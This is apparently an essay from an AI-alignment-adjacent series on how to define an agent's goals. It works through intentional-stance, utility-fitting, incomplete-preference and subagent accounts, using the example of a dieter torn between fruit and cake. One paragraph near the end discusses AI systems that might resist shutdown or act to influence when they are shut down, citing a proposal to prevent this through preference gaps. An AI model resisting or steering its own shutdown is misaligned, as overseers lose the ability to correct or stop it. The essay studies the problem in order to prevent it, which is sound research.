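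Putting a desire into words can also change it. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that people often have to say what they want in order to get it, and that the goal they state ends up more specific than the desire they had in mind. He imagines someone asking for baked beans and the waiter replying, "How many?" Similarly, a customer who orders a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy might have been just as happy with several other lunches, but after ordering, the customer wants that particular one.

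An agent that follows rules, such as a woman who refuses to lie, raises a different difficulty. We can state her rule and use it to predict what she will say in new situations. But if her goal were to tell as few lies as possible, she would tell one lie today to avoid telling five tomorrow, and she would refuse to do that. So either we count following a rule as a goal, which makes it harder to exclude the agent that likes the letter A, or we say that she has no goal in this part of her life. The second option would apply to many people, since *Coherent behaviour in the real world* suggests that almost everyone relies on duties or virtues to some extent when choosing what to do.

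### Dennett's reply

Dennett defends a view on which goals must help us predict behaviour, but people needn't be able to state them. To take the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. In *True Believers*, he argues that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in quantity this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact about whether it has them.

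An obvious objection is that this includes everything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that we gain nothing from this, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its desires to match. The intentional stance does give us predictions about people and animals that we couldn't practically get any other way.

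But whether we need to attribute desires to a system to predict it depends on what else we know. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning its desires, while someone else may find it helpful to say that it wants the room warm. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that if a system has beliefs only when an observer needs the intentional stance to predict it, then we have beliefs from our own point of view but not from the Martians'.

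Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers on the phone. He could have placed the order with countless other finger movements or different words, and the market would have reacted the same way. A Martian that doesn't notice what these possibilities have in common has missed a real pattern, however accurate its predictions are. We can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

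In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form regular black and white bars apart from nine stray dots, we can describe the bars and list the exceptions at about 10 bits each, which takes little more than 100 bits in total. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice real patterns that we can't. The formal measures that compare a goal's complexity with that of the behaviour are also based on this idea.

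His most striking example is a chess computer built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, the computer could be built from about $10^{13}$ cells. An observer who didn't know what it was would see a faint glow, but one who guessed that it was playing chess could ignore trillions of cells and predict its next move by looking for a good move. Because the goal is there before anyone recognises it, the example answers the objection about plans that observers don't understand, but only by dropping the demand that people can state the goal.

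Dennett also rejects the demand for an inner representation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, like sentences in an internal language. Dennett thinks some version of this may be true, but that we shouldn't assume it. A bird's wing follows the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them, and behaviour can follow a pattern without the brain containing a statement of it.

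Shah worries that we may say an agent is pursuing a goal simply because we don't know how it works, and this worry applies to Dennett's view too. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that plays the computer game Dota 2. Once we know that it learned by playing against itself, we can predict that it will do badly against tactics that were absent from its training, such as standing still to turn invisible. If we had relied on the goal of winning, we would have expected a better response. Shah says that calling an agent goal-directed could mean either that we have no better model of it or that the goal predicts its behaviour accurately in new situations. Dennett's view is much more convincing on the second reading. A goal needn't predict everything, however. Dennett says that the intentional stance usually eliminates only about 90% of the legal moves in chess, but that would still reduce 30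 possibilities to three.

### Is this requirement well defined?

The four requirements for a fitted utility function were existence, uniqueness, independence from the fitter's arbitrary choices, and convergence. The rival proposal allows some agents to have no goal, so such agents don't violate the existence requirement. But there should be a definite answer about which agents have one. If we require perfect consistency, hardly any real agent qualifies, and if we allow some lapses, we have to say how many. In the same discussion with Shah, Grace distinguishes an agent that weakly has goals, meaning it is drawn towards something at least some of the time, from one that pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She thinks of this as roughly a gradient, and the rival proposal needs a cut-off somewhere along it.

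Requiring a single coherent goal also doesn't ensure that there is only one candidate. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the behaviour of a woman called Ella in different ways. Suppose they each make 100 predictions, agree on 80, and are right about 76 of those. On the other 20, each is right ten times, with no pattern that would help either of them improve. Both get 86% right and attribute their failures to noise, but they disagree about which parts of Ella's behaviour are noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact that would show one of them to be right. Someone who insists on an inner representation could look for it in Ella's brain, but this would settle the matter only if the brain contains one of the two goals in a form we could recognise.

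The requirement that people can state the goal does worst on independence. What people can state depends on their language, their education and the century they live in. We could choose a reference group, such as educated adults today, but nothing about the agent favours one group over another. We could instead use Dennett's idea of a shorter description, which doesn't depend on what people can state, but then we have to choose a language to measure length in. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises Dennett's position as follows: there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer. On this view, the answer is definite once we specify the observer, just as a fitted utility function may be definite once we specify the domain and the misfit measure.

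The proposal doesn't mention a limit, but if "people could state it" means that they could do so after enough study, we have to ask whether the answer converges as observers learn more. As they gain new concepts, they can state more goals, so the hash-loving alien eventually counts as having one. Learning more has the opposite effect if goals instead have to give us predictions we couldn't otherwise make. The thermostat, for example, no longer counts as having a goal for an engineer who understands it.

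The rival proposal is therefore not yet well defined, and it fails for some of the same reasons as the fitting proposal. Its most useful part is Shah's criterion, which we can apply to a specific agent once we have listed the new circumstances and decided how many failures to allow. Evidence from inside the agent can help us choose between goals that predict its actions equally well. Whether people can state the goal matters a great deal to anyone who lives or works with the agent, but it is a poor test of whether the agent has a goal, because it depends as much on those people as on the agent.

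## What goal inconsistency means under each definition

Suppose a woman decides every morning to eat fruit that evening, but every evening she eats cake instead. Most of us would say she has inconsistent goals, but the fitting and stateable-goal definitions describe her differently.

If we fit a utility function over histories, she is perfectly consistent, because the function gives her a point for choosing fruit in the morning and a point for eating cake in the evening. This function is more informative than Shah's contrived one, since it is short and predicts what she will do tomorrow.

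If we fit a function over outcomes, with one number for fruit and one for cake, we find one goal and many errors. Over 30 days she chooses fruit 30 times and cake 30 times, so the two rankings tie. If she eats three slices each evening and we count each slice as a choice, cake leads 90 to 30 and her morning plans count as the errors. If she also renews her plan four times a day and we count each renewal, fruit leads 120 to 90.

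Under the stateable-goal proposal, she has either no single goal or two goals, each of which passes Shah's test for part of the day. "She wants to lose weight" predicts what she would buy in an unfamiliar shop at nine in the morning, and "she wants cake" predicts which café she would choose at nine at night.

Under the fitting definition, goals are never inconsistent, because a utility function gives each option one number and so can't rank cake both above and below fruit. It can only fit the dieter's actions badly, and a bad fit doesn't distinguish her from someone who reaches for fruit in a dark kitchen and picks up cake half the time. That person would pay for a light, whereas the dieter might pay in the morning for a lock on the fridge. To say that her goals conflict, we need an account that treats the conflict as a fact about her rather than only as a bad fit.

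### Utility functions that must all agree

One such account drops the completeness axiom, so an agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, worked out what happens to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem without this axiom. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, state the result as follows. If the other axioms hold, there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$ exactly when

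$$\mathbb{E}_L[u]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_M[u]\quad\text{for every } u \text{ in } \mathcal{U},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_L[u]$ is the average utility of $L$ according to $u$. If the functions disagree, the agent has no preference. Dubra and colleagues also show that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, so an agent can lack a single utility function and still have a definite set of them.

Suppose the dieter has two utility functions.

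| Option | Morning function | Evening function |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 10 | 4 |
| Fresh cake | 4 | 10 |
| Stale cake | 3 | 7 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 5 |

Both functions rank fresh cake above stale cake, so the dieter prefers fresh cake. They rank fruit and fresh cake differently, so she has no preference between those two. She isn't indifferent between them, because she would then have to prefer fruit to stale cake, and she has no preference there either. The usual way to tell indifference from a missing preference is to make one option slightly worse, which creates a preference if the person was indifferent but may not if the preference was missing.

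Utility functions can agree about a lottery even when they disagree about its separate outcomes. Here they disagree about whether fruit is better than the sandwich, and about whether fresh cake is. But a coin toss between fruit and fresh cake has an average utility of 7 under both functions, so she prefers the toss to the sandwich.

This describes the conflict without implying that either side is the real her. But it doesn't explain why she eats cake every evening, because it is a theory of her preferences and she has none between cake and fruit.

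### A committee of subagents

In *Why Subagents?*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have their own utility function. One of his examples is an agent with no preference between mushroom and pepperoni pizza. If every member has a veto, the agent keeps whichever pizza it already has and won't pay even a penny to swap. The pizza it ends up with therefore depends on which one it started with.

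Wentworth's later post *Why Not Subagents?* gives financial markets as the original motivation. A market of traders who each maximise utility can be impossible to exploit even if the market itself doesn't maximise any utility function. He argued that we can view any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences as a market or committee of this kind.

If both subagents had a veto, the dieter would keep whatever she had. After she bought fruit in the morning, her evening subagent would want to swap it for cake, but her morning subagent would veto the swap. Instead, her two subagents seem to take turns, each with full control for half the day. So the committee model describes her only if we replace the veto with a rule for which subagent is in control at each time of day.

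Vetoes can also be wasteful. Suppose she has a sandwich for each of the next two days, and we add up utilities over the days. One subagent blocks swapping a sandwich for fruit, and the other blocks swapping one for fresh cake. But making both swaps would raise each subagent's total utility from 10 to 14, so the committee would accept them if it voted on them as a package instead of one at a time. A character in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* objects that competent systems should avoid this kind of dependence on the starting point, because it makes them pass up guaranteed gains. The character representing Wentworth replies that we can expect many real systems to avoid money pumps, but far fewer to take every guaranteed gain.

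It also isn't obvious that an agent should always take such gains. Before having children, someone might think that having either of two possible children would be equally good. Once they have one of them, they would refuse to swap that child for the other, even with a reward added. They are turning down a gain according to their earlier preferences, but few parents would call the refusal a mistake.

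### Preferences that hold in every context

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start from choices instead of utility functions. They want economists to say what is better for a person whose choices conflict without guessing at the person's underlying objectives. They separate the options on a menu from ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may influence the choice but that someone choosing on the person's behalf would ignore. Examples are the time of the choice and which option is the default. A person unambiguously chooses $x$ over $y$ if they never choose $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

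For the dieter, the time of day is an ancillary condition. She chooses fruit over cake in the morning and cake over fruit in the evening, so she doesn't unambiguously choose either over the other. If she always takes fresh cake over stale, she still has a strict preference for fresh cake. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if every menu can come up in every condition, and the person maximises some utility function within each condition, their rule ranks one option strictly above another exactly when all those functions do. The rule can therefore leave fruit and cake unranked without assuming that the dieter contains two selves.

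They also consider adding the time of choice to the description of the options, as a fit over histories does. Her choices would then not conflict, because "cake that she chooses in the evening" and "cake that she chooses in the morning" would be different options. But a friend who buys dessert for her can't give her either of these, only cake that the friend chose, and her own choices contain no information about whether she wants that. By contrast, colour can belong to the description of an option, because a red car is red whoever chooses it.

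Some people would count only her morning choices, because the sight of cake undermines her self-control. Others would count only her evening choices, because in the morning she can't properly appreciate how good the cake will be. Bernheim and Rangel allow excluding some choices for a good reason, but they think we can't settle this dispute from the pattern of choices. If we count both, we have to accept ambiguity about what she wants.

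Their rule never overrules a choice that we have agreed to count, and they prove that no other rule with this property settles more comparisons. But a single mistaken choice can undo a ranking. If the dieter absent-mindedly takes stale cake over fresh once in ten years, she no longer unambiguously chooses fresh cake, unless we can justify excluding that choice.

### Drives that depend on context, and goals that change

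The dieter may not have a ranking that covers the whole day. She may instead act on heuristics that particular situations trigger, as *contra strong coherence* proposes people do. This view is called shard theory. Stepping on the bathroom scales might activate her concern for her health, and seeing cake might activate her desire for it. We could test this by serving cake at breakfast. If she eats it, seeing the cake affects her choice more than the time of day does.

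A commenter on the post expects agents to resolve the conflicts they notice among the things they care about, but not to become utility maximisers in every part of their lives. For example, the dieter might stop keeping cake in the house without deciding how much weight gain a slice is worth to them.

There may be no such exchange rate for her to find. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, argues that an agent can have several utilities, such as love and income, that can't be combined on any meaningful scale. Early in a chess game, players can't calculate all the way to a win, so they watch indicators such as the number of pieces, control of the central squares and time left on the clock. How they trade these off changes with the position and the opponent. Edmonds concludes that the trade-off results from the decision rather than motivating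 it. If we infer a single utility function from each decision and then use it to explain that same decision, the explanation is circular unless the function also predicts other decisions.

On this view, an agent has to learn its goals by finding a workable way to combine its indicators. Edmonds suggests that an agent with two equally good models of its goals might switch between them, finding neither satisfactory for long. The dieter could be doing this every day. Edmonds adds that only empirical evidence could justify assuming that agents act as if they maximise a single utility, and considers the existing evidence inconclusive at best.

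Her goal might also really change between breakfast and dinner. In that case she has no conflict at any one moment, just as someone who becomes a vegetarian at 40 isn't in conflict with the meat-eater they were at 30. But a daily change that she can foresee is harder to treat this way, because she could act now to prevent it.

The forum post *Humans are not agents* similarly describes someone who doesn't want to live past 100 but predictably wants, every year, to live until the next. If we go by the yearly wish, the person wants to live forever. Asking which preference they would endorse after reflection may not settle the matter, because the answer can depend on whom they talk to first. Suppose they will accept the advice of whichever of two philosophers they meet first, and then never change their mind. Whoever arranges the meeting decides what the person will want. Likewise, if the dieter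 would be equally persuaded by a doctor or a pastry chef, asking what she would want after reflection doesn't reveal a goal she already has.

### Is inconsistency a defect?

The usual argument that this inconsistency is a defect is the money pump. Suppose the dieter starts each day with cake, pays \$1 in the morning to swap it for fruit, and pays \$1 in the evening to swap back. She still eats cake, and she loses \$730 a year. If she values money at both times, refusing both swaps would have been better under either of her utility functions. We can therefore criticise her behaviour without deciding whether she really wants fruit or cake. But we can't use the argument to decide which preference she should change, and she can avoid the loss without changing either by refusing the morning swap if she knows she will swap back in the evening.

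An agent with incomplete preferences can lose in a different way. Suppose the dieter has fresh cake and someone offers her fruit for it. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. Later someone offers her stale cake for the fruit. She has no preference between those either, so she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with stale cake, although she could have kept the fresh cake, which she prefers.

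The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but the claim that capable agents will satisfy them needs further assumptions. Thornley thinks a crucial assumption in the argument for completeness is probably false. The argument works only if the dieter ignores what she has already turned down. She could instead make it a rule never to take an option she likes less than one she gave up earlier. She would then keep the fruit rather than swap it for stale cake, because she gave up fresh cake and prefers it to stale.

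Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends the money pump for completeness, replies that she has no reason to refuse at the second step. The fresh cake is gone by then, and stale cake isn't worse than any option that remains. His argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen from then on. He argues for this principle separately in a book.

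Sami Petersen, who also works on incomplete preferences, has developed a more general rule under which an agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps. He proved that an agent that follows it couldn't have done better given its knowledge and values, even if its model of the world is wrong. The result holds however large or complicated the sequence of choices is.

If Gustafsson is right about separability, an agent that follows one of these rules may be irrational. But it doesn't lose anything to the pump, so we can't use the pump to argue that competition or self-interest will force it to complete its preferences. Separability is a principle about how an agent ought to choose, and many people who use money-pump arguments want to know how capable agents will choose.

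Some preference gaps may even be useful. *The shutdown problem* proposes training AI systems to have incomplete preferences, so that they are useful but don't resist shutdown. Thornley considers an agent that lacks a preference between a short trajectory and a long one, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's life. If the agent were indifferent between the two, a small improvement to either would give it a reason to influence when it shuts down. If it has a preference gap instead, it can still lack a preference after a small improvement, just as the dieter lacks a preference between fruit and either kind of cake.

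### Cycles and gaps

Cyclic preferences are harder to defend than gaps. The agent that cycles through A, B and C strictly prefers each new option it pays to swap for, so it can avoid the loss only by acting against a current preference. An agent with a gap only has to decline a swap to an option it didn't prefer. If we offer all three options at once, the cyclic agent prefers another option to whichever one it picks, whereas an agent with gaps but no cycles can always pick an option without preferring another.

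Gaps and cycles in preferences also affect fitting differently. *Why Subagents?* explains that if preferences contain no cycles, we can order the options so that each comes after those it is preferred to, and use its position as its utility. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. When there are gaps, several orders work. If the agent has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, for example, pepperoni can have a utility of 1 and mushroom 2, or the reverse, without contradicting any of the agent's preferences. When preferences form a cycle, every strict ranking of the options contradicts at least one preference.

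Hara and colleagues show that we can describe an agent with cyclic preferences as a committee too, but with a different voting rule. They keep completeness and drop transitivity. The agent strictly prefers one lottery to another if every member of at least one coalition does, and any two coalitions have a member in common. Suppose three members have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and any two of them form a coalition. Two members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the agent's preferences form a cycle. If each member has a veto instead, the agent has no preference between any two of the options, because at least one member objects to each comparison.

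They also prove that an agent of this kind has no strict cycles exactly when we can choose the coalitions so that they all share a member. A shared member rules out strict cycles because every strict preference needs that member's agreement. The member's utility therefore rises with each step and can't return to where it started.

Preferences can be very odd without containing a cycle. In many experiments, people prefer a bet with a high chance of a small prize to one with a low chance of a large prize, but would sell the first for less than the second. Economists have often taken this as evidence that people don't have preferences in the usual sense. Hara and colleagues construct preferences that produce this pattern, contain no strict cycles, and satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except transitivity. An agent with such preferences can always find a best option on a finite menu.

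Observing a choice from a larger menu can turn a cycle into a gap, where two options are left unranked. Bernheim and Rangel consider a person who picks $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $c$ over $a$, and picks $a$ when all three are available. The last choice shows that the person sometimes picks $a$ when $c$ is available, so they don't unambiguously choose $c$ over $a$. This removes the cycle and leaves a gap between $a$ and $c$. If we had seen only the choices from pairs, the cycle would have remained. If the person had picked $b$ from the full menu, the gap would have been between $a$ and $b$.

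Whether the dieter has a cycle or a gap depends on how we treat the time of day. If we ignore it, she strictly prefers fruit to cake and cake to fruit, which is a cycle of two options. If we treat it as an ancillary condition, she has a gap. If we make it part of the options, she has neither, and we are again fitting a utility function over histories.

### Can an agent be mistaken about its own goal?

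Suppose the dieter tells a friend that her goal is to lose weight. If we fit a utility function over outcomes and count each of the three slices of cake she eats in the evening, she is wrong, and a friend who kept good records of her eating would know her goal better than she does. If we instead assume that she discounts the future hyperbolically, we may conclude that she is right about her goal and that eating the cake is a mistake. A utility function over histories can treat her statement as one more action to explain, by assigning a point of utility to saying it. Her statement is then evidence that she likes saying it, rather than a report that could be true or false.

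The fitting definition also rules out one kind of mistake. She can be wrong about which function fits her best, but she can't discover that the best-fitting function was never what she wanted, because by definition it is her goal. Bernheim and Rangel's approach has a similar consequence, although it is about welfare and not goals. They don't assume that there is an objective behind her choices, so although she can be wrong about what she would choose, nothing she chooses in a context that counts can be unambiguously worse than another option on the same menu.

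Under the stateable-goal proposal, she is mistaken if she thinks that losing weight is her only goal. If we require a goal to influence her behaviour, she is still right that losing weight is one of her goals, because it shapes her mornings. People can also have goals that they deny but others recognise. For example, a man may say that he argues to find the truth, while his friends notice that he loses interest as soon as he has won.

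If she is a committee, her statement may be true of the member in charge when she speaks and false of the others. If Edmonds is right that agents have to learn their goals, we should expect her to get them wrong at first. If her goal really changes during the day, she is right when she says in the morning that she wants to lose weight and in the evening that she wants cake, but she is wrong to expect the morning's goal to last until dinner.
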